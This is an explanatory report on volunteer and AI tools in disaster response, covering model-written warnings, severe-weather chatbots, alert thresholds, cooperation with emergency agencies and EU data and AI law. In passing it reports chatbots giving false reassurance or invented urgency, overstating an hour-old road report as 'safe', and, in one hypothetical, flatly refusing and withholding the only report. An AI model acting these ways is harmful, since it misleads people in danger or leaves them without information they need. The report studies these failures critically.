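Some officials already use chatbots to produce warnings. After Hurricane Isaias hit the US Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager published a chatbot-made graphic showing where high winds might threaten the Alabama coast. The graphic was wrong, according to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026). Bittle also reports that most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but experts believe many staff use it anyway.

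For *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write more than 100,000 warnings for 13 kinds of emergency. They gave it lists of events, mostly drawn from archives of real alerts and attacks, along with official US safety instructions and advice on tone from Sutton and Kuligowski. Two crisis communication experts reviewed 1,000 of the warnings. Five contained wrong advice, and 38 needed small edits, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion".

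Wrong advice in one warning out of 200 is a good rate for first drafts, but not for messages sent without anyone checking them. The experts didn't compare the warnings with ones written by people. Their review is also little evidence of how often the model makes factual errors, because it started from events that the researchers treated as true. In a real disaster, it might start from a false report of a closed bridge. The shortened instructions printed in the paper require the place, the threat and advice, but not a sender or a time, the two items that officials most often omit. The researchers recommend using such systems to assist experts rather than replace them.

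The researchers also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1, on some kinds of emergency and tested it on a kind left out of the training. In comparisons scored by a larger model, the warnings from a version given the official safety instructions were rated better 63 to 74 percent of the time. A volunteer who uses a model to write a warning about an unfamiliar hazard should therefore probably paste in official advice.

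Adding official instructions to the prompt doesn't work equally well in every language. In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) trained the same small model on warnings in English, Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. For each language, one native speaker with experience in crisis communication then compared three versions of 50 warnings. When the prompt included official instructions, the Bulgarian judge rejected all three versions of 13 warnings because of errors in the text. Without the instructions, the judge found an acceptable version of every warning.

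Automatic scores did not reveal the problem. On a measure of how closely the meaning matched a human translation, the Bulgarian warnings scored 0.911 with the instructions and 0.912 without them. Each language had only one judge, so some of the preferences may be personal taste, but the judges of the Bulgarian and German warnings also reported grammatical errors and unfinished text. Larger models would probably make fewer of these errors, but a team would not notice them in a language that none of its members can read.

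A correct translation can also contain details that are wrong for the reader's location. The original warnings gave the American emergency number, 911, which the researchers had to change to 112 for European readers.

Model-written text isn't necessarily easier to read. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that the models' articles were more complex and presented less evidence than human-written ones. Those articles were much longer than a phone alert, so the findings may not apply to alerts.

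These findings are a reason to give the model a small job. Before the rainy season, a volunteer group can write a dozen warnings in standard wording, with blanks for the place and the time, and ask native speakers to translate them. During a flood, the model only has to find those two details, which a volunteer can check much faster than a whole paragraph. If nobody knows when the water will arrive, the time should stay visibly blank until a person decides what to write, because a model asked for a complete warning may make up a plausible time.

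### Telling readers that AI wrote the message

Research on disclosing AI use gives mixed results. Cheng, in *Building trust in AI during crises*, describes US and UK surveys in which people trusted a crisis message more when it disclosed that AI had helped write it, especially if it also mentioned human oversight. Cheng's summary gives no sample or effect sizes. Dolan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*, reports on a study in which people found human-written crisis messages more credible than AI-written ones. In some other experiments, people rated the same text as less accurate when it had an AI label.

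The mention of human oversight may explain part of the difference. The kind of message may explain more, since a company's statement in a scandal has to seem sincere, while a flood warning has to be accurate. *To run or not to run* (2025) describes a more relevant experiment, in which 420 people from a disaster-prone community are assigned to read a hurricane alert from a person or an AI system, with or without a wrong shelter address. The researchers expected the AI's mistake to reduce trust more than the person's, but the abstract reports no results.

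General warnings about AI reduce trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people received structured information about the risks of using language models for health questions, and 116 did not. Average trust was 2.73 on a five-point scale with the information and 3.13 without it. But a general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it may also make people more suspicious of correct ones. As with unchecked reports, a specific note is more useful. A note such as "Ana phoned the shelter at 3:10 p.m." also names somebody who is responsible.

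Human checks delay warnings, and delay also affects trust. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (2026), a study of earthquake alerts on smartphones, found that people's trust rose when an alert arrived before the shaking and fell when it arrived during or after it. A two-minute check is a short delay when a flood is two hours away. An earthquake alert may give only seconds of notice, so people have to test the system in advance instead of checking each alert.

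### When a chatbot can't see the warning

People can now mill, or seek confirmation of a warning before acting on it, by asking a chatbot. Someone who has just received a flood alert may ask whether there is anything to worry about, and a calm answer could lead them to disregard the alert. Chatbots often make errors about breaking news, and here the error may be something the chatbot leaves out, which the user has no way to notice.

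*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured how often a weather assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, gave false reassurance, meaning that it described conditions as calm or free of threat during an alert. Fadurudeen recorded real conditions and official alerts in US cities in October 2026, then replayed 69 cases with an active alert and 32 without one. Some versions of the assistant received the alerts, and others received only the current weather.

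| What the assistant had | False reassurance during an alert | Some alarm on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the full original instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 |
| No alerts, and an instruction to admit this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 |

Telling the assistant to say that it couldn't see alerts did not make it safer. It said so in 12 answers, but 31 others still sounded reassuring, compared with 26 without the instruction. That difference could easily be chance. A more capable model might give more cautious answers, but no model can report an alert that it hasn't received.

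With alert data, the assistant stopped giving false reassurance but still raised false alarms. Under neutral instructions, it reported some danger on 28 of 32 quiet days, though it rated the danger worse than "minor" on only one of them. Adding one sentence instructing it to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency reduced the number of false alarms from 28 to 10.

Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person who labeled the answers. The first round of labeling found false reassurance in six of the full version's 66 answers, and a second round with more detailed categories found none. The sample also had essentially no tornado or hurricane alerts. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but the gap between assistants with and without alerts is too large for them to explain easily. An automatic search for reassuring phrases caught only 4 of the 57 false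 reassurances, so builders who want to test a chatbot need to read its answers.

Even correct advice can cause trouble if many people follow it. If a chatbot sends 500 people to the nearest shelter, which has 200 beds, 300 of them have to go back out into the storm. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CrisisChat*, a prototype for floods, estimates where people will go and recommends shelters by weighing distance against expected crowding. The team is looking for funding to develop it further and describes no trials with users.

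Amateurs have released such services with less preparation. During Super Typhoon Uwan, a startup in the Philippines and a group of volunteers used AI-assisted coding to build Bagyo.app in 72 hours. Its AI agent, AERIS, directs people donating food or medicine to an evacuation or relief center. John Sedano, a co-founder, told the cryptocurrency news site BitPinas that the platform could handle up to 2,000 users and that the team was rebuilding it to handle more. BitPinas' *Vibe Coded in 72 Hours* gives no figure for how often AERIS names the right center and mentions no testing of its answers.

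Advising donors is a fairly safe first use, because a wrong answer usually wastes only a trip and some donated rice. But the founders want AI agents to run the system with "minimal supervision" from people. If the same agent began directing families to shelters, a wrong address could leave them outside in a typhoon. The team would need to test it again for that purpose, even if it had never misdirected a donor.

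### A question about a road

Suppose a wildfire is burning near a town. At 3 p.m. a resident asks a volunteer chatbot, "Is Canyon Road safe?" The tool finds one report in its database, posted at 2 p.m.: "Canyon Road clear, just drove it." The model answers, "Yes, Canyon Road is clear and safe to drive."

The report was true when the driver posted it. The first error comes from the search, which ranks reports by how well they match the question, without considering their age, and this one matches very well. The model then adds two more errors by changing "clear at 2 p.m." to "is clear", and "clear" to "safe". The driver never said the road was safe for anyone else. Goodrich and colleagues warn that a route somebody recommended hours ago may now be in the fire's path or full of fire engines, and that the person who posted it may drive a four-wheel-drive truck.

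If an open road has a 10 percent chance of closing in any 15 minutes, it has a 66 percent chance of still being open after an hour (0.9 to the fourth power). A chatbot that says the road is open based on an hour-old report would be wrong about one time in three, and its answer would sound the same whether it was right or wrong.

With a timestamp, the answer becomes "A driver reported Canyon Road clear at 2 p.m. There is no newer report." The road is just as likely to be closed, but the resident now has a reason to call a neighbor or look for smoke before leaving. The software should insert the time directly from the database, because Fadurudeen's results suggest that a model instructed to mention the limits of its information would not do so reliably.

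A link to the original post gives the resident more information to judge by. The post may show that the driver used only the lower half of the road, and somebody may have replied at 2:40 that the police were turning cars around. But the resident needs a working connection and time to read the post, so the link can't replace the timestamp.

The chatbot could also refuse to answer. Replying "I can't advise on road safety" prevents the false "yes", but it withholds the only report there is, and the resident may guess and choose a worse road. The chatbot would be more helpful if it declined to call the road safe but gave the old report, the time of that report, and the highway agency's phone number. It should also say whether it checked for official closures and found none, or couldn't check. If the fire is minutes away and there is no other road out, a 66 percent chance may be the best option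 the resident has.

Builders can also make road reports expire, much sooner than entries for donation points. Goodrich and colleagues suggest showing only recent posts, such as those made within an hour of the search. That limit would just include this report. With a 30-minute limit, the chance that the road is still open would be at least 81 percent under the same assumption. A shorter limit means fewer outdated answers, but the tool will more often have no answer.

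### False alarms, missed floods and silence

A Venezuelan developer who built a missing-persons registry called Civis is turning it into an alert service for floods and landslides. It will combine open satellite data with rainfall forecasts and send warnings by text message and WhatsApp to rural communities that get no official warnings. Silicon Canals predicts that the service will save lives but reports no tests. The main risk is probably in deciding when to send a warning rather than in how to word it.

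To test the software, the developer could first run it on data from several past rainy seasons, learn from residents and local newspapers when floods happened, and count the hits, misses and false alarms. The service could then run for a few months with only the team seeing its alerts. Neither step puts anybody at risk, though a rare event such as a landslide might not occur during the test.

Suppose a village floods on two days a year. A warning tool on a sensitive setting catches 90 percent of floods and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the other days, or about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter setting catches 70 percent of floods and gives about four false alarms a year.

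Whether the sensitive setting is safer depends on how people react to its false alarms. If 30 percent of residents still respond to its alerts and 70 percent respond to the stricter setting's, then on average 27 percent of residents leave before a flood under the sensitive setting (0.9 × 0.3) and 49 percent under the stricter one (0.7 × 0.7). The sensitive setting does better only if more than about 54 percent of residents keep responding to it.

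Research on how people react to false alarms is mixed. Fadurudeen cites a tornado study in which a county's actual false alarm rate predicted how people responded, but not how many false alarms they thought there had been. A survey of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States suggested that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated. Sutton told Congress that Texas, where the most people opt out of phone alerts, also issues the most alerts about abducted children, often statewide. She added that nobody knows whether fatigue is why people opt out. The 30 percent in the example may therefore be too pessimistic, but a village that gets 18 false alarms a year might well start ignoring alarms.

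False alarms are also more dangerous in some places than in others. Walking to a school on higher ground in daylight is a nuisance, but crossing a swollen stream at night to reach it could kill someone. Residents can tell the builder which route is safe after dark, and the warning can include it.

The alternative to an amateur alert may also be poor, because even official systems are slow and rely on informal help. *Warning and evacuation* (Sorensen and Mileti, 1988) found that emergency systems could usually warn a population in three to four hours, and that with less than an hour's notice some people got no warning. In the studies it analyzed, half the public heard informally from friends and family. Mobile phones have since changed these figures, but the findings suggest that a household texted by a volunteer can pass the warning on to several others.

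In villages with no official warnings, Civis could help a great deal even if it missed half of all floods. Suppose 60 percent of residents would notice the rising river in time by themselves. If they keep watching it and the service catches half of all floods, 80 percent will know in time on average, assuming the two methods fail independently. But if residents stop watching and rely on their phones instead, the figure falls to 50 percent, which is less than the 60 percent who would notice without the service.

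Each alert can therefore tell people to keep watching the river because the service will miss some floods. A short weekly message would also show residents that the service is still running, since they otherwise couldn't tell a broken server from a dry week. The service should mark that message as a test in a form that other software can read. Fadurudeen's early data included ten tsunami warnings, all of which were official tests, and the assistant had no filter to keep them from users.

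## Working with official responders

A volunteer tool can show that a street is flooded, but official responders usually have the helicopters, the pumps and the authority to close the road. Responders often make little use of what volunteers send. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, high school students in New Jersey drove around their neighborhoods and tweeted what they saw. An official quoted by Federal News Network recalled the reaction at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) national coordination center: "Wow, this is the best intel we have." He did not know how much the tweets had influenced decisions, because nobody could be sure they were accurate.

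### Why good reports go unused

If a volunteer group emails a county emergency center a list of 400 flooded addresses, there may be nobody free to open it. *Engage and Mobilize!* reports a 2022 survey of 153 emergency professionals. When asked about using social media in an emergency operations center, 36 percent named a lack of staff or management support as the most critical barrier. Most respondents had several roles, so the person who reads the email may also have other work to do, such as ordering sandbags.

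The list may also be in the wrong form. The volunteers may have made a web map, while the center works from a spreadsheet. Some jurisdictions in the same study still had to send reports to other agencies by fax. Even a spreadsheet is hard to use if it lists addresses in the order the messages arrived, because a boat crew needs them grouped by street.

If 90 percent of the 400 addresses are right, 40 are wrong, and the list doesn't show which. Phoning every household at three minutes a call would take 20 hours. Unverified information was the second most common barrier in the survey, at 29 percent. *Barriers to Use of Social Media by Emergency Managers* (Plotnick and Hiltz, 2016) also places trustworthiness and information overload among the three most important barriers to collecting data.

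Large international relief organizations routinely act on imperfect information offline, yet hold the public's contributions to a stricter standard, so doubts about accuracy can't fully explain their reluctance. When their staff do use social media, they rely on people they know or on those people's contacts. The stricter standard makes some sense, because an official can phone a colleague who gave a rough estimate and will remember how good the last one was. A group that formed on the night of the flood has no such record, even if its information is better.

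Officials also worry about blame. Hughes, Palen and Peterson, in *Social Media and Emergency Management*, describe fears of acting on false information and of failing to answer a real request that arrived online. The second fear may discourage an agency from inviting online requests at all, since it can more easily defend never having seen a message than having ignored one.

The official who receives a volunteer list of people stranded on roofs probably can't send a boat. In the US command system, one section collects information and plans the next period of work, often 12 hours long, while another carries out the current plan. If the list goes to the planners, it may not be used until morning, so volunteers need to reach the rescue dispatchers instead. The same hierarchy controls messages to the public. Hughes and colleagues note that an information officer needs the incident commander's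 permission before telling the public anything, which makes it hard to correct a rumor within minutes.

Some of these barriers have weakened. Hughes and colleagues summarize interviews from 2009 in which Colorado information officers wanted to use social media but lacked their managers' permission or support. By 2022, more than three-quarters of respondents to the *Engage and Mobilize!* survey said their agencies used it daily or weekly. Much of that use was to inform the public, however. A third of the answers about its purpose named public communication, and less than a fifth named continuous monitoring. Respondents thought social media was least valuable for working out what victims need, which is the information many volunteer tools collect.

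The survey probably makes agencies look keener than they are. It recruited respondents through professional networks and LinkedIn, and some questions had only 83 answers. More than a third of the responses came from Portugal, where volunteers already work closely with the authorities.

### Working on request: the Digital Humanitarian Network

Andrej Verity and Patrick Meier, who had disagreed about the Haiti map, launched the Digital Humanitarian Network together in April 2012. Meier had promoted the map, while Verity, a UN information manager, had seen only red circles on it. The network gave relief organizations a single place to ask for help from many volunteer groups, some of which made maps while others collected or analyzed data.

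An organization sent the network one request. The coordinators reviewed it, asked the member groups who was available and put together a team. In December 2012, the UN's humanitarian office asked for photos and videos of the damage from Typhoon Pablo in the Philippines, with the place and time of each. The team searched more than 20,000 social media messages within a day, and the UN published a map based entirely on the results.

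This system settles the format before anyone starts work, and somebody is waiting for the result. It also spares agencies from dealing with a dozen groups at once. But the volunteers can only help with what somebody asks for, so a small town that had never heard of the network could not use it. Of five early requests, four came from UN offices or humanitarian organizations and one from the government of Samoa.

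In late 2019, the network announced that it would stop activating teams. Its stated reason was that traditional relief organizations had learned to use modern tools themselves, but the difficulty of keeping volunteers ready through long gaps between requests may also have contributed. Small local agencies had not caught up to the same extent. Most of the US emergency managers whom LaLone and colleagues later surveyed still needed help with digital maps.

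### Joining the agency: Virtual Operations Support Teams

A Virtual Operations Support Team, or VOST, is a group of digital volunteers whom an agency already trusts and calls on for help with social media. The idea dates from 2011. In a case study of that year's Shadow Lake Fire in the US Pacific Northwest, Palen and two colleagues describe how trusted volunteers monitored social media and communicated with the public for the team managing the fire.

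Volunteers and agencies start working together before a disaster. Henrico County, Virginia, checks volunteers' backgrounds and references and gives them up to eight hours of training, including the basics of the command system. When an incident occurs, the agency activates the volunteer team and tells it what to look for. Members search from home and send what they find to a contact inside the agency, who knows which colleague can act on it.

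Government Technology reports that after a tornado hit Oklahoma City in May 2013, the National Weather Service asked Oklahoma's team to find damage reports on social media. During a 2021 flood in Wuppertal, Germany, a team sorted posts from eight platforms into 23 categories and gave priority to threats to health and safety.

Much of a volunteer group's work with official responders depends on its contact inside the agency. *Digital Volunteers in Emergency Management* (2019), a fact sheet from the emergency managers' association IAEM, recommends creating a liaison post within the command structure. It warns that agencies that ignore social media may have "less information than even ad-hoc volunteer groups" in a catastrophe.

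VOSTs have lasted longer than the Digital Humanitarian Network's activations, probably because many of their members already belong to emergency organizations. *Utility of Virtual Operation Support Teams*, which surveyed teams in seven countries, says these connections often distinguish VOSTs from other digital volunteers. A retired dispatcher knows what an incident commander needs and whom to call. But teams still struggle to recruit and keep members, and people with such careers may not speak the languages or know the neighborhoods of those in most danger. A team that works for an agency would also find it hard to publish information that embarrasses that agency.

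Some volunteer groups earn officials' trust while working outside government. In an interview for *Engage and Mobilize!*, a member of a national volunteer organization recalled that no government agency supported it at first. It later gained more followers than the national civil protection agency. During the 2022 fire season, VOST Portugal monitored fires, shared information in real time and helped agencies allocate resources. A large audience gives officials a good reason to cooperate with a group, but it doesn't show that the group's information is accurate.

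### One task at a time: photos after Hurricane Sandy

After Sandy, FEMA asked volunteers to help with one task, reviewing aerial photos of the damaged coast taken by Civil Air Patrol planes. Volunteers used a website called MapMill to view the photos and judge the condition of buildings and roads. *How to Make Crowdsourcing Disaster Relief Better* (Chan, 2012) reports that more than 3,000 people had assessed 5,131 images by the afternoon of November 2, four days after landfall. A week later the total was over 24,000.

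FEMA knew where the photos came from, so it had to trust volunteers only to judge what the photos showed, not to report events. It had also defined the question they answered. The 5,131 images had received over 12,000 views, or about 2.3 each, and the average volunteer had made about four judgments. One careless person could therefore have little effect on the results, although two viewers who disagreed about an image would produce a tie. Volunteers, FEMA and the Civil Air Patrol had tried out the method earlier that year, before the storm, on photos from an exercise in California.

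Chan, a doctor who had worked in Haiti, praised the effort and then asked whether it had helped. The totals don't show whether it had, because they measure views rather than correct judgments or better decisions. She wanted researchers to evaluate such projects while they were running. She also called for intermediaries who would find out what responders needed and deliver it in a usable form.

Volunteers grading a set of photos can stop once they finish without letting anybody down, but the next disaster needs new volunteers and perhaps new software. Geo Week News' *When the Sky Closes In* (2026) describes #PhotoMappers, a group that began in 2017 and turned a similar task into an ongoing service. It maps photos of disaster damage for emergency managers, who rely on it most when clouds keep planes from taking pictures.

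Before accepting a job, the group's organizers check whether enough of about 15 experienced volunteers are free. If the job looks likely to last more than a few days, they bring in others from a pool of 700, and the experienced volunteers switch to checking the photos. The group stands down once good aerial pictures arrive. In a Pennsylvania county with few full-time emergency staff, officials used the map to find a badly damaged area and sent people there. After floods in Hawaii destroyed water gauges in March 2026, the US Geological Survey asked the group for evidence of where the water had been.

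The article's sources are the organizers and satisfied agencies, so it doesn't show how often a photo ends up in the wrong place. But agencies have kept coming back for nine years, which is better evidence of usefulness than the first week's view count.

In all these arrangements, someone inside an agency wanted the work before the volunteers began. This removes most of the barriers, but it also means volunteers help mainly where officials are coping well enough to ask. In Houston in 2017, officials were too overloaded to brief anyone.

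### Hurricane Harvey

When Harvey flooded Houston in late August 2017, the city's 911 center received several times its normal number of calls, and many callers waited or couldn't get through. LaLone and colleagues point out that US emergency managers still expect people to ask for help by ordinary telephone. People who couldn't reach an operator posted their addresses on Facebook and Twitter, and volunteers copied these appeals into online maps and spreadsheets. Other volunteers, some of them far from Texas, used the walkie-talkie app Zello to direct private boats to the addresses. The best-known crews belonged to the Cajun Navy, a loose group of boat owners from Louisiana.

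LaLone and colleagues say that such groups travel to disasters against emergency managers' wishes. Officials around Houston did not all agree on this, since the head of Harris County's government publicly asked people with boats to help. Officials can want the boats and still be alarmed at not knowing where they are.

The volunteers helped mainly by adding boats and people to answer appeals at a moment when no agency could have found the boats or hired and trained the people. They could also take requests that contained only a photo or a relative's secondhand message, which an overloaded phone line handles badly.

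But households that called 911 and also posted online were now on several lists. Suppose 1,000 households are waiting, and officials and volunteers can make 500 trips each. If both groups have all 1,000 addresses and choose independently, on average 250 households get two boats and 250 get none. With a shared record of who is going where, every household gets one. The less the lists overlapped in Houston, the fewer trips would have been wasted.

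A boat could also arrive at an empty house because nobody had closed the request, as often happens with missing-person entries. Voice messages made this worse, since a dispatcher who joined at midnight could not easily look up what others had said at ten.

Some volunteers died, several of them when the current carried their boat into power lines. Trained crews face such dangers too, but a dispatcher in an official center is more likely to know which streets have live wires than a volunteer in another state. Nobody can compare these deaths with a reliable count of people saved, because no single log covered both official and private boats.

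Volunteers and officials could have avoided much of the duplication without a joint command. A shared table listing each address, who was going, when they set out and whether they had finished might have been enough. Only registered crews should be able to see it, because it would also show burglars which houses were empty. Someone at the 911 center would still have to accept and update the table, which an agency can agree to in a quiet month but hardly during a flood.

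### Officials in Venezuela and Colombia

After the June 2026 earthquakes, the Venezuelan authorities restricted civilian access to La Guaira, the worst-hit state, when traffic began to slow ambulances and rescue machinery. Motorcyclists were bringing water, food and medicine into damaged areas, but their engines also made it harder to hear survivors and distracted the search dogs. This account comes from *The Invisible Infrastructure Beneath the Rubble*, a Caracas Chronicles essay by the Venezuelan researcher José Abdelnour Nocera that draws on reports by Reuters and others.

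The same government had been slow to send heavy equipment, and relatives were digging with hand tools. Engineers and universities complained that officials were slow to involve them in judging which buildings were safe. Officials blamed misinformation for the public's anger and insisted that only official information was true, but the government's count of 157 missing people made that claim hard to accept.

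Abdelnour Nocera thinks the restrictions probably served both to improve the rescue and to protect the government's control over access, information and credit. He describes a vicious circle in which people bypass officials because they expect delay or interference, their independent efforts cause congestion and unverified reports, and officials cite the disorder as a reason for tighter control. His essay is an opinion piece and can't establish what officials intended. But the circle would continue even if every official meant well, because the public's distrust and the disorder caused by independent efforts are enough to sustain it.

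In Colombia that August, officials disagreed among themselves. Pereira's city government said there was only one official collection center for aid and told people to rely on official channels to avoid fraud. Diana Ramírez, who coordinates disaster management for the surrounding department of Risaralda, saw potential in the volunteer map that became alluda.online. In a story published in The Star, she said her office's work was "sometimes very manual" and that she planned to bring the map's builder together with her disaster experts.

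Both positions are defensible. With so few people checking the map, a thief could have listed a false donation point. But the official advice would have caused serious problems if everyone had followed it. One of the unofficial points, a brewery, received dozens of trucks, ten tractor-trailers and a plane. A single center probably could not have handled all that along with everybody else's donations.

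A warning about fraud could have been more specific. The city could have visited the largest donation points, published a list of those it had confirmed and let the map's owner mark them. Two employees each visiting ten points a day could have checked 40 in two days. Residents had to choose between one official center and a hundred unknown points, and the list would have given them a reason to prefer some of those points to others.

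### Does the usual advice work without trust in the state?

The usual advice to volunteers is to build a relationship with an agency before the disaster, sign an agreement, find a liaison and deliver reports in the agency's format. This advice comes mostly from the United States and Europe, and it assumes that the agency can act on a report and that the people described in the report would be content for the agency to have it.

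In Colombia these assumptions were partly true. Residents complained that the government was slow and bureaucratic, but the regional office was willing to talk. A builder in that position can approach several levels of government and start with whichever answers. But Ramírez had only announced her plan, so the case shows that officials can be open to such tools but doesn't show whether the cooperation worked.

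In Venezuela the advice could do harm. A team that worked inside an agency would lose the reports of people who feared that agency. The builder of one registry wanted to keep his name out of the press for fear of retaliation, so it would be hard for him to sign an agreement with the interior ministry. Confirmation from officials is also weaker evidence when they have political reasons to deny a problem.

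Cutting off all contact with a distrusted state would also be a mistake, because it still controls the roads, the airspace and most of the cranes. Volunteers can separate information about places from information about people. They can share reports of a blocked road, or of a collapsed building with no rescue team, with anyone who might act on them. Names, phone numbers and the whereabouts of relatives should go only to recipients the family has approved. Some details about places are also sensitive, such as the address of a clinic that treats protesters, so someone who knows the area should review the list of places.

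Official responders can also send information to volunteers without exposing anybody, because the authorities learn nothing about residents by doing so. For example, rescue teams regularly stop their machines to listen for voices. If they told volunteer groups "engines off around the Playa Grande towers until 3:20", motorcyclists could wait or take another street. Volunteers would lose nothing by complying, and anyone nearby could check the message by listening for whether the machines had stopped.

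Where the state is absent or feared, volunteers can work with a hospital, a foreign rescue team, the Red Cross or a UN office instead. Any of these can ask for a specific product, as FEMA did with its photos. The frustrated engineers in Caracas could have given volunteers a task of this kind. Residents might have photographed cracks in columns and walls, and engineers abroad could have sorted the pictures by how urgently each building needed an inspector. This could have helped a few inspectors decide where to go first, although the engineers could not have declared a building safe from a photo.

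Each alternative partner has its own difficulties. The researchers at George Mason University who were adapting their tools for Venezuela's recovery planned to approach the US State Department. The department has money and influence, but the United States had removed Venezuela's president earlier that year, so some Venezuelans may be reluctant to send information to a project connected with it. Lin Wells, an adviser to the team, said that "sociology always tops technology" and that outsiders have to build trust with local people and develop solutions with them.

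### When AI writes the reports

AI almost entirely removes one old barrier between volunteers and agencies, the difference in how they format information. A language model can convert a volunteer map into an agency's spreadsheet format, sort the addresses by street and write a summary in official style. It also makes such reports so easy to produce that agencies may receive far more of them than they can read.

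Suppose an emergency center has time to read 30 volunteer reports a day and picks them at random. If 40 arrive and 20 of them are useful, it reads about 15 useful ones. If volunteers start using AI and send 400, of which 60 are useful, it reads only four or five useful ones. The center is then worse informed than before, even though volunteers are sending three times as many useful reports.

Officials used to be able to judge a report partly by its appearance, because a well-organized one suggested that somebody trained had spent hours on it. With AI tools, a student, a VOST member and a hoaxer can all produce the same neat document in a minute, and twenty such documents may repeat one original post. Appearance is now nearly useless as a guide, so officials will probably rely even more on senders they already know.

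The agency can also have a model read the incoming reports. George Mason's team is developing a system that lets officials query scattered recovery data in ordinary language. This could save a lot of searching, but a model's summary of another model's summary may be two steps removed from anyone who saw the flood. *Engage and Mobilize!* recommends that such technology support people's judgment rather than replace it. Its survey ended before ChatGPT appeared, so the share of officials who worry about unverified information may well be higher now.

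Volunteers can make a report easier to trust by measuring its accuracy before they send it. A group with a list of 400 flooded addresses can pick 20 at random and phone them, which takes an hour. If 19 are right, the accuracy of the whole list is probably somewhere between 75 and almost 100 percent. That range is wide, but it is much more useful to a dispatcher than a well-written summary. The group can put the result at the top of the list, with the time of the calls and the name of someone the dispatcher can call. The method fails if the phones are down or only the safest residents answer, and the group should report that.

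Agencies can test unfamiliar senders in the same way and keep the results for the next disaster. Otherwise, relying on known senders would shut out places without established volunteers. An official could spend an hour a day reading a random sample of strangers' reports. In the example above, this would turn up few useful reports, but one of them might come from a town that nobody else has mentioned.

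## Law, standards and proposals for governance

Lawmakers have written their rules mostly for companies, agencies and professional aid workers, and those rules cover volunteer tools unevenly. Someone in Europe who publishes a list of missing people takes on many legal duties, while someone whose chatbot tells residents whether to leave a burning town has very few. An agency can ignore a volunteer's evacuation map, but it usually can't stop the volunteer from publishing it.

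### Personal data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a builder of a missing-person registry who is based in the EU, even if everyone listed is in Caracas. It can also apply to a builder in Buenos Aires whose site is aimed at families in Spain. It doesn't protect dead people's data, but the registry's operator can't tell who has died, so they have to treat everyone listed as living.

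The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, such as a family's own list of relatives to call. The exemption doesn't cover public websites, though many volunteers would assume that a free site they built at home is a private matter. The EU's Court of Justice decided this in 2003, under an earlier law with the same exemption. Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, had published a web page about her parish colleagues that mentioned one of them had injured her foot. The court held that a page open to an indefinite number of people was not a household matter, and that her charitable purpose made no difference.

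The operator needs a legal ground for handling personal data. One ground under the GDPR is that the handling is necessary to protect somebody's vital interests. *Recital 46* of the regulation, reproduced by activeMind.legal, gives natural and man-made disasters as an example. According to the legal commentary *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)*, the ground covers serious threats to health as well as to life, but a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice requires a narrow reading.

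Two days after an earthquake, vital interests are a good legal ground for processing a report that a man was last seen in a collapsed building, but they are a much weaker one four months later. The operator could then turn to legitimate interests, a ground that allows processing for a reasonable purpose unless the person's own interests outweigh it. A mother's wish to find her son would normally pass that test. But a woman who has left a violent husband may not want him to find her through a registry, so the operator needs a way to remove her entry at her request without revealing her location to him.

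Face search is harder to justify. A photograph on a web page is ordinary personal data, but it becomes biometric data, which has much stronger protection, when software turns it into a template for identifying someone. The operator then generally needs the person's explicit consent, or has to show that the processing protects vital interests and that the person can't consent. An unconscious patient can't consent, but it's debatable whether the same is true of someone who could consent if anybody could reach him, such as a man staying with friends while his phone is dead. The UK regulator's guidance on the similar British law, ICO's *Vital interests*, rules out this ground for biometric and health data if the person is capable of consenting, even if they refuse. Limiting searches to unconscious patients doesn't solve the problem, because the software also needs a template for each of the thousands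 of missing people it compares them with.

Silicon Canals said the Venezuelan platforms were collecting biometric data on a mass scale without a legal basis. That may be right about the face templates, at least by European standards, but it is too broad for the ordinary reports of names and last known places.

Britain has also created a legal ground for using personal data in emergencies. The ICO's *Emergencies condition* limits this ground to events covered by the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, so a major flood could qualify but a fire at one company's warehouse would not.

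The EU is revising the GDPR, but none of the changes had become law by late 2026. The member states announced their position on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations on a final text can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. The member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and allow some use of sensitive data for biometric verification, with safeguards. Verification normally means checking that someone is who they claim to be, so the exception probably wouldn't help a volunteer searching for one girl's face among 30,000.

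### Does the EU AI Act reach volunteer tools?

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, including some uses in emergency services. Builders of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, test for accuracy and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A system lawfully on the market before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Volunteer tools tend to change every night during a disaster, so they may soon lose this exemption.

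The act's definition of a provider, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes individuals who put an AI system into service under their own name, even free of charge, so unpaid volunteers can have a provider's duties. Releasing the code of a high-risk system as open source doesn't remove those duties.

But the emergency category is narrow. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, or set priorities for dispatching them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggest reading "emergency calls" in line with EU telecommunications law, as communications, including texts and video, to a center that a public authority runs or that the state recognizes. Under this reading, messages to a volunteer's WhatsApp number aren't emergency calls. Emergency services are likewise those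 that national law recognizes, which can include search and rescue organizations.

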